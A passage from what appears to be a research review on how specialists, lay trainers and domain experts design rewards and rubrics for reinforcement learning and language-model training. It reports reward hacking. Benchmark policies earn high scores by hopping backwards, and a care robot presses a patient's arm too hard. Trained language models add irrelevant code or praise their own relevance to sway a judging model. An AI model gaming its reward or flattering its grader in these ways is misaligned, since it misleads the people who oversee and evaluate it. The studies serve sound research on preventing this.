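*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) tested how often people create such cycles, which it calls positive circuits. The trainers were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, so probably few had studied reinforcement learning. They taught a simulated robot a 19-step route to water by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. The robot's program learned to predict each trainer's rewards and used these predictions as its reward function.

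Thirty-five of the 42 resulting reward functions contained a positive circuit. Two-thirds of the trainers gave more reward than punishment, but half of those who mostly punished also created a positive circuit.

The discount factor determined whether a circuit did any harm. At 0, the robot considers only the immediate reward, so praise works as an instruction to take that step. At 1, a circuit is worth more than any route that ends. The study's significance tests imply that all 10 robots reached the water the maximum five times at 0, compared with 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. Knox and Stone also tested 19 reward functions from people who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 led to the worst possible score.

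The researchers found a remedy that did not depend on the trainers. They sent the robot back to the start each time it reached the water and let it keep collecting reward, so reaching the water no longer ended its reward. Most robots then succeeded even at a discount factor of 0.99. When the researchers blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 successful robots at 0.99 found another way to the water, while none did at 0 or 0.7. The remedy worked less well with a program that mostly updated its estimates for nearby squares, as many practical algorithms do.

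### Praise as a message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, argue that people use rewards to tell the learner which steps are right. A learner that treats praise as a message can work out the intended route and follow it to the end. The same praise misleads a learner that tries to collect as much of it as possible, because it rewards going round in circles.

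In their first experiment, 39 people recruited online watched simulated dogs make every possible move on a three-by-three grid. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house and stay out of the flowerbeds. After each move, the participant chose a response on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Thirty-six of the 39 created at least one positive reward cycle.

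The researchers asked each participant separately which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing. They counted a loop through the flowerbeds only if that participant thought the dog would accept the punishments for the sake of the rewards. The longest loop went up the path and back through the flowerbeds in six moves. Someone who praises every correct move and scolds every wrong one gives four praises and two scoldings on this loop, for a total of +1. The participants' average was +1.20.

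Sixteen of the 39 participants rewarded a dog for stepping onto any path tile, even in the wrong direction. They scored the dog's position, much as the specialists in the grid study scored situations.

A teacher might praise each step at first and then stop once the learner has understood. Ho and colleagues tested this with a simulated dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever the participants did. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days, participants still rewarded the intermediate steps, but about half as much as before. The six-move loop was then worth about zero, which would be a late correction for a learner that had found it on the second day.

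In three further studies, each with 180 people, the learners responded to the feedback. Some took it as a message about the right route, and others tried to maximise it. People taught the whole task to the first kind. The reward-maximising learners generally learned to stay on the path, but many kept walking along it without entering the house. A simulated teacher that rewarded only reaching the house and punished wrong moves could teach every kind of learner. Yet in the two studies with dogs, participants whose dog was exploiting their praise did not reduce their praise any more than other participants did.

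Knox and Stone saw trainers adjust more. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer at 0.9 said that the robot hardly responded to the reward key. These trainers may have adapted to the learner or just seen more bad behaviour to punish.

The abstract of *Punishment*, a later study, somewhat supports the idea of reward as communication. It reports that people expect a punishment that costs the recipient nothing to work as well as a costly one, as long as it conveys the message.

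### Worse mistakes or different ones

The failure rates don't show whether newcomers do worse than specialists. In Knox and Stone's robot task, 83% of the reward functions contained a positive circuit, while in the grid study 53% of the specialists' rewards failed the hard test. But the tasks were different, the robot's trainers had only two keys, and the specialists could revise their reward values and train again. A positive circuit also does no harm if the learner is short-sighted, so it isn't always an error.

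Newcomers and specialists seem to make similar mistakes for different reasons. Someone who praises a dog for each good step is giving clear instructions, but the learner doesn't treat them as instructions. The specialists knew that their agent would maximise the return and still chose rewards that made it stay at the water. Newcomers would therefore have to learn what the system does with a reward, which takes a minute to explain, and then do the arithmetic that most of the specialists neglected. None of these experiments tested whether the explanation helps.

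Newcomers also make some mistakes that specialists probably make less often, such as the sign errors in the robot-arm exercise mentioned earlier. Sign errors are easier to catch than a reward that adds up wrongly, because the arm visibly moves the wrong way.

In some tasks the misunderstanding makes no difference. Ho and colleagues point out that if the learner makes only a single choice, such as which lever to press, a reward has the same effect whether it serves as a message or an incentive. The same should hold when a domain expert gives one score to a finished piece of text.

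Nearly all the specialists in the grid study added intermediate rewards that their algorithms didn't need, but they may not have picked up the habit from their courses, because people with no training also readily reward intermediate steps. The dog trainers could have done nothing until the dog reached its house, but only about one response in ten was at or near "doing nothing". The experiment asked for a response after every move, which probably encouraged them to give one. Lack of training might still be an advantage if newcomers who have never heard that sparse rewards are slow simply reward success, but no experiment has given them a free choice. Rosenfeld and colleagues told their students to write a shaping reward, and Bhattarai and colleagues built intermediate rewards into the tool.

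## Aids for people who write rewards

Many of the mistakes in the grid study were in arithmetic that a computer can do. If a designer supplies a few example runs and says which are better, a program can add up the rewards in each run and check whether the reward function ranks them in the same order. Other aids take over more of the designer's work, either by having a language model write the reward function or by having the learning system treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Researchers have tested these aids mostly on specialists or in simulation, so how much they help domain experts is still largely unknown.

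### Scoring a reward against a ranking

Muslimani and colleagues turn the comparison of example runs into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, a program ranks the same trajectories by return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Without ties, the formula reduces to the Kendall's tau used in the overfitting experiments.

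Their example uses the driving returns from earlier. The last column shows a variation in which staying parked earns 11.

| Outcome | Person's rank | Return | Return if parking earns 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Staying parked | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Safe on nine trips in ten, crash on the tenth | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Crash | 4 | −50 | −50 |
| Coefficient | | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The original reward function ranks risky driving above staying parked, but the person prefers staying parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Lowering the crash penalty below −90, as worked out earlier, would raise the coefficient to 1.

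In the variation, one pair is again in the wrong order and the coefficient is still 0.67, but the best policy is now never to leave the parking space. The coefficient weights every pair equally, although the top pair matters most for the final policy. Muslimani and colleagues want the coefficient to cover the whole ranking because a system's behaviour during learning can matter too. A designer should therefore check which pairs disagree as well as the score.

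The coefficient can be computed without training an agent, so a designer who relies on it is less likely to fit the reward to one algorithm. But it can't show whether an algorithm will learn from the reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the coefficient unchanged, and a rescaling of about that size probably ruined participant P20's reward for one algorithm in the grid study.

The result also depends on which runs the person ranks. On the grid task, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions with 12 runs and again with 1,200, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.83. That is a good result for little work, since 12 runs give only 66 pairs. However, all their runs had the food and water in adjacent corners, the easy case in the grid study. A ranking of such runs could miss a fault that matters only when the food is far away.

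### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who had all done reinforcement learning research. For each choice, participants picked which of two reward functions for the grid task better matched a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs. They made some choices without help, some with the coefficient for each reward, and some with the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. A choice counted as correct if agents trained with that reward did better on the task metric.

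Participants were right 65% of the time without help, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with both the coefficient and the chart. Without help, six of the 11 did no better than chance, but three made no mistakes. They chose in about half the time with the coefficient, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison excludes the time needed to rank the runs.

The task metric served as the "domain expert" and generated the ranking. Since the metric also determined the right answers, participants could do well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient, without understanding either reward. The study is good evidence that the coefficient identifies the better reward on this task, but weaker evidence that it helps people understand rewards.

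One reward was also much better than the other in 11 of the 12 pairs. Agents trained with the better reward averaged between 30 and 52 steps without hunger, and those trained with the worse one averaged fewer than 2. All 11 of the worse reward functions gave the agent reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and none of the better ones did. Someone who knew to look for an agent that collects rewards at the water could have answered these 11 pairs correctly without any aid. Many specialists couldn't, which fits the earlier finding that they neglect how rewards add up.

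### Tuning eight weights

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a second group of 11 practitioners, who all had advanced degrees and used reinforcement learning in their work, set the reward weights themselves. Their task was to get a simulated spacecraft to land on a pad by choosing eight weights, for things such as approaching the pad, tilting, firing an engine, crashing and landing safely. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert, watching 148 pairs of video clips and choosing the better clip in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs.

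Every participant could see the return of each clip under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient, which summarises how well those returns match the expert's choices. The researchers then trained agents with each person's final weights. On average, agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. Tuning was laborious for both groups, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

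The averages conceal a lot of variation between individuals.

| Final coefficient | Participant saw it | Landings on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% | 89 |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% | 80 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% | 19 |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% | 55 |
| 0.68 | No | 0% | 8 |
| 0.64 | No | 99% | 86 |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% | 5 |
| 0.61 | No | 0% | 21 |
| 0.42 | Yes | 0% | 16 |
| 0.41 | No | 0% | 54 |
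| 0.24 | No | 0% | 79 |

The 20% average comes from one person whose agents almost always landed and four whose agents never did. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, according to the researchers' one-sided test. If one more person in the smaller group had succeeded, that probability would have been about 20%.

The three people with the lowest coefficients all made sign errors. One gave 20 points for crashing, and the other two rewarded the spacecraft for moving away from the pad. So specialists make this mistake too, and the coefficient reveals it, although one of the three could see a score of 0.42 and stopped anyway.

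Above 0.6, the coefficient predicted success poorly. The people who scored 0.68 and 0.62 chose similar weights, with 10 for a safe landing, −10 for a crash and the same reward for approaching the pad. The one with the higher score also subtracted 0.1 for each engine on every step it fired, and penalised tilting more heavily. Two hundred of these fuel deductions add up to 20 points, the difference between the rewards for landing and crashing, which is probably why these agents never landed on the pad. The expert had preferred quick crashes to ones that wasted fuel by hovering first. The fuel penalty may therefore have improved agreement with the expert on pairs of failed runs while making a successful landing less worthwhile.

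The person who scored 0.73 rewarded only safe landings. Their agents may have failed because they seldom landed by chance early in training, or because the reward didn't require them to land on the pad. The coefficient doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A program can also choose the weights. When the researchers used one to find weights that maximised a smooth version of the coefficient on all 148 comparisons, agents landed on the pad in 70% of runs. This is close to the result for people who saw the coefficient, and it suggests that a domain expert could compare clips without choosing any weights. But someone still had to supply the eight terms. For a simulated hopping robot, the researchers trained neural networks on six people's ratings, without any list of terms. The resulting policies scored about 1,011 on average, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the task's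 own reward.

### Rewards written by language models

A designer can also ask a language model to write the whole reward function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the usual method as a loop. The model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and proposes several reward functions. A program trains a policy with each one and evaluates the results. The model then revises the most successful reward function, using feedback such as the success rate, and the loop repeats. In one round on a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight reward functions, and the policies trained with them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

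A full search is still trial and error, but it trains about 40 policies, whereas the specialists in the grid study tried about four reward functions each.

The paper introduces BIRD, an October 2026 benchmark that compares such methods under equal conditions. The researchers, from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, used Claude models to write the rewards. They tested 30 design choices that they or others had expected to help, and only four clearly did:

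- keeping the policy from the point in training where its own return was highest
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the model its last four exchanges

Revision often added little. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, 16 reward functions written in a single round did about as well as 16 written over several rounds with feedback, though more rounds helped on three harder tasks. First drafts were already much closer to the benchmark's own reference reward than random rewards were, ignoring differences due only to safe shaping. Across 40 combinations of method and task, revision brought the reward significantly closer to the reference in one and moved it further away in ten.

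The researchers suspect that later rounds mostly adjust weights. If so, the loop may repeat the specialists' habit of changing a reward until one algorithm learns from it. BIRD used one learning algorithm for each group of tasks, so it can't show whether the revised rewards would work with other algorithms.

Some methods compare stored runs before training, much as the coefficient does. In one experiment, the only check was whether a reward gave an expert's run a higher score than a random run, and none of about 600 candidates failed. Such easy comparisons are of little use because a faulty reward can pass them.

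High scores also didn't guarantee sensible behaviour. Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them, and rated whether the policy completed the task and whether it did so naturally. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. The benchmark's reference reward was therefore at fault, and a better search would only have found more ways to exploit it.

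The ratings are weak evidence for fine distinctions because they came from two people who helped design the study. On clips that both saw, they agreed less about naturalness than about completion. Obvious cases are easier to judge, since few people would call hopping backwards a natural way to walk.

Some failures are hard to see in a video. The care robot that pressed dangerously hard on a simulated patient's arm earned a high reference reward but did poorly on a separate measure of the patient's preferences. Video doesn't show force, and the raters' judgements of completion tracked the benchmark score much less closely on the care tasks than on the robot-arm tasks. A language model also judged the clips, and on high-scoring policies its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

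Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) found in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* that describing the task more fully often doesn't help a language model write a better reward. They asked a model to write rewards for setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to diabetes patients and driving on a highway. Even when they gave it an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the reward it wrote often agreed with the true one no better than a reward written with no description. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on 500 runs to measure agreement.

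Their alternative uses the language model only to choose what to measure, such as the number of critical cases and the severity of a lockdown. A program then generates pairs of outcomes and asks which is better, for example few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown or more cases under looser rules. It fits the weights to the answers, and the resulting rewards agreed much better with the true ones.

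A doctor could answer such questions without knowing how rewards accumulate, because each question compares the totals for a whole run. The program also changes at most two measurements at a time to keep each comparison simple. However, no doctor has tried it. The answers in the experiments came from the true reward or from a language model, so they weren't affected by fatigue or changes of mind as a person's might be.

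### Treating the written reward as evidence

Even a careful designer can't anticipate every situation a system will meet. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Alice considers only grass and dirt, so her reward function has no sensible value for lava. If the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight through it.

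In the proposed solution, the robot treats the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants. The robot also needs to know which maps she had in mind. None of them contained lava, so changing the reward for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour on them. The robot therefore can't learn anything about lava from Alice's choice, and it should consider a wide range of values for it.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the target and −1 for each square of dirt it crosses. A short route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses seven squares of dirt.

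| Value of lava | Return for the short route | Return for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −13 | 3 |
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 20 | 27 | 3 |
| Average | 7 | 3 |
| Worst case | −13 | 3 |

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot take the detour, because the short route still has the higher average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it plan for the worst case, which favours the detour. The drawback is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, since it can't tell whether something new is good or bad.

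The method rests on an assumption about the designer, that a reward function is more likely to be chosen the better it works in the situations the designer had in mind. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × R)

where R is the average true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those situations, and β (beta) expresses how much the robot trusts the designer. If one reward function produces a true return 1 higher than another, the robot considers Alice e^β times as likely to write it. That is about 2.7 times as likely if β is 1, and 148 times if β is 5. At 0, the written reward tells the robot nothing.

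This assumption may not describe real designers well. Many specialists in the grid study, including P23, wrote rewards that worked only when the food was close to the water. An agent told that P23 had pictured nearby food could infer that the reward didn't specify what to do about distant food. But if it assumed P23 had considered both cases, it would conclude that P23 wanted it to stay at the water and never eat. The instructions mentioned random corners, so even an accurate record of them would have misled the agent about which cases P23 had considered.

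The specialists shared the habit of ranking situations instead of adding up rewards, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume a simple pattern of errors. They left systematic errors and tests with people to later work, and used simulated designers in their experiments. The robot reliably avoided lava in simple maps where it had a sensor for each terrain. It also did well when the designer's reward depended directly on raw sensor readings, but less well when the reward depended on a classifier's labels of grass, dirt or target. With labels, it was harder for the robot to infer a reward over the raw readings that would explain the intended behaviour, and it had to work out how uncertain to be at the same time.

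A robot could ask the user questions instead of avoiding everything unfamiliar, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such questions to be essential. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed a version of this approach for people who teach by demonstration. Suppose a user shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, keeping it away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot detects from the demonstrations that it has learned little about the distance to the person. It then offers two movements that differ in that distance, asks which is better, and tells the user what to focus on.

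In simulation, the targeted questions improved on a standard method by up to 30.8%, with the largest gains when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with human users, the targeting and the explanations each significantly improved the reward the robot recovered. This is more direct evidence than the lava experiments provide that such aids help with missed side conditions. However, the robot can ask only about features it has already been given, so it wouldn't ask about the coffee's temperature if nobody had included it.

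### Starting from objectives

Shi and Knox designed their August 2026 framework explicitly for people without training in reinforcement learning. The designer starts by listing everything they want and asking why each item matters. For a car journey, avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes both matter because they save money, while avoiding traffic matters because it saves time. Asking these questions should help the designer remove rewards for a particular way of driving, such as the lane-change penalties in the driving review.

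The designer next finds something measurable for each objective and draws a diagram of which measurements affect which others. An algorithm uses the diagram to select the cheapest set that covers them all. A measurement counts as covered if it is in the set or if all its causes are covered. For instance, if harsh braking and swerving were the only causes of passenger discomfort, the designer could penalise those two and skip the passenger survey. But if the diagram left out a cause, such as cabin temperature, the reward would not penalise a car that drove smoothly but overheated its passengers.

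Finally, the designer sets the weights by answering hypothetical questions. Someone who would accept a trip ten minutes longer to avoid two harsh stops values avoiding each stop at five minutes or more. The next question tests a different exchange rate. With only two terms, each answer can halve the range of possible rates, so ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms.

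The method skips any question that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can't contradict one another. But a careless answer permanently rules out the right weights, and no later question can reveal the mistake. This is a weakness in a tool for newcomers, because several people in the apple-picking study changed their idea of respectful behaviour as they saw new examples.

The framework is still theoretical. Shi and Knox report no experiments with specialists or newcomers, and describe their work as a step towards an interactive system for people outside the field. Domain experts may well be better than specialists at naming objectives and their causes, but it is unknown whether they could draw a usable diagram without help.

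## Domain experts writing criteria for language-model answers

Domain experts who write a rubric avoid most of the arithmetic of reward design, because a judging model gives each finished answer a single score. Dietitians and teachers know many side conditions that a specialist in reinforcement learning would miss, but they may still leave out some that seem too obvious to write down.

### What dietitians and teachers asked for

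In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five registered dietitians, who averaged twelve years of experience, and five licensed mathematics teachers, who averaged eight. None of the ten had written evaluation criteria for a language model before. The researchers also recruited five lay users who had received nutrition advice and five who had been helped by a tutor or teaching assistant. Five language models also wrote criteria, with brief instructions.

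The three nutrition scenarios concerned breakfast cereal, Crohn's disease and weight loss, and the three algebra scenarios concerned giving a hint, correcting an error and explaining quadratic equations. Participants read a scenario and wrote criteria for about ten minutes. They then read three answers from different language models and spent about fifteen minutes revising the criteria or adding new ones. The table paraphrases some of the results.

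| Scenario | Domain expert | Lay user | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal | Under 20% of the daily value for added sugar, at least 10% for fibre and for protein | Every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | A detailed assessment of the added sugars |
| Weight loss | No specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting | Examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advice against harmful or unsustainable diets |
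| Correcting an error | Tell the student that they divided when they should have subtracted | Point out any mistake and ask questions to re-teach | Appropriate notation and step-by-step calculations |

The experts applied professional standards that weren't in the scenarios, such as the sugar limit. Lay users cared more about cost, plain language and layout, and the models mostly restated the requirements in the scenarios.

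Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about asking the user follow-up questions, for example about dietary history. The lay users and the models wrote none. A model trained without this side condition would not be rewarded for asking about someone's history before giving advice.

For the algebra scenarios, however, the models wrote an average of 8.6 criteria about mathematical accuracy before reading any answers, while the teachers wrote 2.8. The teachers probably assumed that the algebra would be right and concentrated on how to teach it. A grader built only from the teachers' criteria might give a high score to a patient, well-paced explanation that contains a wrong step.

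Some of the models' criteria contradicted what the experts wanted. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps. One dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term "glycemic index", but a model's criterion required them to explain it. Training with the models' criteria would have rewarded what these experts objected to.

The averages are rough because each field had only five experts. The models date from 2024, and better ones with fuller instructions might write less generic criteria. Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether the experts' criteria lead to more reliable scores.

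### Criteria drift

People often change their standards once they start reading answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this criteria drift. The study's nine participants were industry practitioners who could program and already used language models at work, so the original evidence doesn't come from domain experts. They evaluated a model that picked out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. A tool suggested criteria, and the participants marked outputs as good or bad.

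Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for instance, first failed any output that contained an entry other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass those in which most entries were proper nouns. Another participant couldn't decide how the model should treat hashtags and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

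The 2026 study found drift among domain experts too. Before reading any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. They also added criteria in response to specific errors. The dietitian who ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting also ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling, because an answer had recommended them. The interviewers had asked everyone to refine or add criteria after reading the answers, which must account for some of the change.

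Drift can improve a rubric or weaken it. The dietitian filled a gap in the criteria, but the two practitioners who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have got used to the model's mistakes. Szymanski and colleagues also found that the groups' criteria became more alike after reading the answers, because everyone wrote about features they had just seen, such as bulleted lists. They ask how much of the drift is a real change in standards and how much is overfitting to a few answers.

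Several practitioners in one study wished they had looked at outputs before choosing criteria, whereas Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria first, so that the answers don't narrow their view. An expert can do both by writing a list of criteria, reading some answers and then adding to the list, while being slow to delete or relax anything on it.

### Why drift matters more in training

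If a rubric is used only to evaluate a model, its author can read a sample of answers, revise the criteria and then score more answers of the same kind. During training, however, the answers change in response to the rubric, so by the end the model may produce answers unlike any the author has read.

Suppose a weight-loss rubric rules out ketogenic diets and fasting but doesn't mention carb cycling, which one answer in 100 recommends. If the rubric is only used to evaluate answers, the omission affects about 1% of the scores. But if the rubric is used as the reward in training, and answers that recommend carb cycling happen to score slightly better on the other criteria, each update might raise their odds by 5%. After 100 such updates, 57% of answers would recommend carb cycling. A dietitian who read 20 answers before training would probably not have seen any that recommended it.

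Researchers have seen models develop behaviours that a fixed rubric didn't cover. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a model trained to write research reports sometimes included irrelevant Python code, which its original rubric didn't penalise. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier case in which answers praised their own relevance and the judging model often treated that praise as accurate.

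Rezaei and colleagues dealt with this by adding criteria during training. Their program compared the current model's answers with those of an earlier version, and a language model turned the differences into new criteria. On science and mathematics questions with rubrics written by experts, the model scored 39.2 when trained with the fixed rubrics and 41.5 when trained with the added criteria as well. The test rubrics contained none of the added criteria, so the improvement didn't come just from training on the test's wording.

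However, the instructions required the language model to base every new criterion on one of the two answers and not on its own knowledge. It could therefore detect irrelevant code in an answer, but would have trouble detecting that both answers lacked a question about allergies. Szymanski and colleagues saw the same limitation in their models, which wrote criteria about what the answers contained, while the experts also wrote about what was missing.

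*MetaRubric* (2026) describes another method that adapts its rubrics. For medical conversations, it starts from physicians' criteria. Nobody appears to have tested the obvious alternative, in which the expert periodically reads new answers during training and revises the rubric.

### From workshop to automated score

Someone also has to turn the expert's sentences into instructions that a judging model can apply. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed this process for 12 weeks at a US university, where a researcher joined a three-person team building a chatbot to give teaching advice to faculty. The domain experts were teaching consultants, researchers who studied teaching, and professors.

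The developers first drafted the criteria from online guides to good practice. They found the draft too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's answers with the judging model's scores, and then tried the chatbot themselves.

Several experts struggled with the task. They tended to think about how the chatbot should behave instead of how a judging model would read a criterion. One found it hard to remember that "the LLM was evaluating the chatbot, and we were evaluating the criteria". When they disagreed with a score, they reworded the criterion, but they couldn't rerun the judge to check whether the new wording helped, so their changes stayed small. One expert suggested editing the criteria live and watching the scores change, much as the specialists in the grid study could change a reward and train again.

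The developers then asked experts to rate chatbot answers so they could check the judging model against those ratings. The experts had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied and justify each rating, which proved too tedious to continue. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that they had learned from the workshops how the experts would apply the criteria. They then adjusted the judging model's instructions until its rankings more closely matched both groups' ratings. The final scores therefore reflected both the experts' judgement and the developers' idea of it. The scores were also unstable, and the technical lead noted that adding something to the judging model's prompt could change them.

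The team tended to discount criteria that most answers met perfectly, which would be dangerous in training. The technical lead explained, "If most of the scores are perfect, maybe that criterion is not important." This makes sense for comparing two chatbots, because a criterion that both always meet can't distinguish them. But at the start of training, answers often already meet a side condition. If every answer currently protects a client's confidentiality and the developers drop that criterion, the reward no longer penalises a model that stops protecting it.

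The team used the scores to compare models and guide changes to its chatbot, which it had fine-tuned on example conversations. It didn't use the scores as a reward. The case also comes from one small team, though its shortage of expert time is probably common.

### Results with rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rubrics from different sources. They used about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, for training and another 1,000 for testing.

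| Basis for the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A judging model's overall mark, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| A judging model's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics did better than those a model wrote unaided, but no better than those it wrote after seeing a good answer to each question. The physicians' result is surprisingly weak, because the test also used physicians' rubrics and so should have favoured them. The rubrics the model wrote after seeing good answers scored 1.1 points higher, but that gap is too small to show that they were better. Elsewhere the paper gives 37.2% for rubrics written by the same model with reference answers, so scores for similar set-ups can differ by at least 1.1 points.

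A stronger model may need less help writing rubrics. When GPT-4o wrote them without reference answers, the model trained with them scored 34.2%, close to the result for physicians' rubrics, although this comparison used slightly more training questions.

Rezaei and colleagues got a result more favourable to human-written rubrics, which led to a score of 39.2 on their expert questions, against 37.1 for model-written ones, and did better on seven of nine measures overall. But people had also written the rubrics for the expert test. On a separate multiple-choice science test, the model-written rubrics were slightly ahead, at 36.6% against 36.2%.

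Experts can also contribute judgements and let someone else write the rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a method from the investment company Vanguard for rewriting a user's question so that a search engine finds the right document. Subject-matter experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. Their explanations became a rubric with four weighted criteria, which a judging model scores from 0 to 2.

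| Criterion | Weight | Example score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning of the question | 0.35 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Keeps important names and dates | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Makes the question more specific | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Is one clean line of text | 0.15 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | 0.75 |

The researchers checked the rubric against expert grades they had held back, then combined it with an automatic measure of the search results. They trained a small model with several rewards and counted how often the right document appeared among the top three results. The score was 68.0% with a simple hit-or-miss reward, 71.9% with a graded search reward and 74.0% with the expert rubric added. Leaving the question unchanged also scored 71.9%, so only the versions with the rubric improved on the original question. The rubric's weight hardly affected the gain. Two other judging models that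 never saw the rubric also slightly preferred the resulting answers.

This is good evidence that the rubric helped, but weaker evidence that it needed experts to write it. Bansal and colleagues didn't compare it with a rubric written by a language model, which might well have included keeping the meaning and the names. They also tested it on general-knowledge questions instead of financial documents, where the experts' knowledge would have mattered more. They warn that any blind spot in a small group of experts can spread through the trained system.

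### Conditions that experts supply and omit

The best evidence that people supply missing conditions comes from a test of models that judge answers. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked judging models to pick the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. The models were about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own. The people who wrote rubrics included requirements that the prompt only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for the elderly.

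Much of this may be common sense, since people without medical training can also think of rest breaks. Zhang and colleagues call their annotators experts but don't show that the annotators worked in the relevant fields. They also selected pairs in which the worse answer looked better, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five domain experts rated model-written rubrics for computer tasks between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and expert-designed ones between 4.4 and 4.6. The main difference was in unusual cases, such as a website that blocks the system with a CAPTCHA. These small average differences could still matter in training, because a model may learn to exploit a case that the rubric omits.

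Gunjal and colleagues similarly suspect that writing good "pitfall" criteria, which warn against likely mistakes, requires human intuition and domain expertise. When they removed the model-written pitfalls, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%, but they didn't test pitfalls written by physicians.

Tests based on experts' rubrics can also hide experts' omissions. If physicians routinely leave out a requirement because every colleague knows it, it will be missing from both the training rubric and the HealthBench test, and a model could violate it without losing points on either. Rubric scores can also rise without a real gain, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns.

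None of these studies compares a domain expert's rubric with one by a specialist in reinforcement learning, so the claim that experts catch what specialists miss is an inference from comparisons with lay users and language models. The inference is reasonable for requirements such as the dietitians' follow-up questions, but the teachers' short lists suggest that experts need a prompt or a second author to cover basic correctness. Szymanski and colleagues propose that a language model draft the routine checks and that experts add professional standards before anyone reads an answer. In the algebra scenarios, this would combine the models' checks for correct mathematics with the teacher's rule about stopping after one step. The researchers have not yet tried this approach in a real project.

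## Domain experts as authors of graders for hosted training

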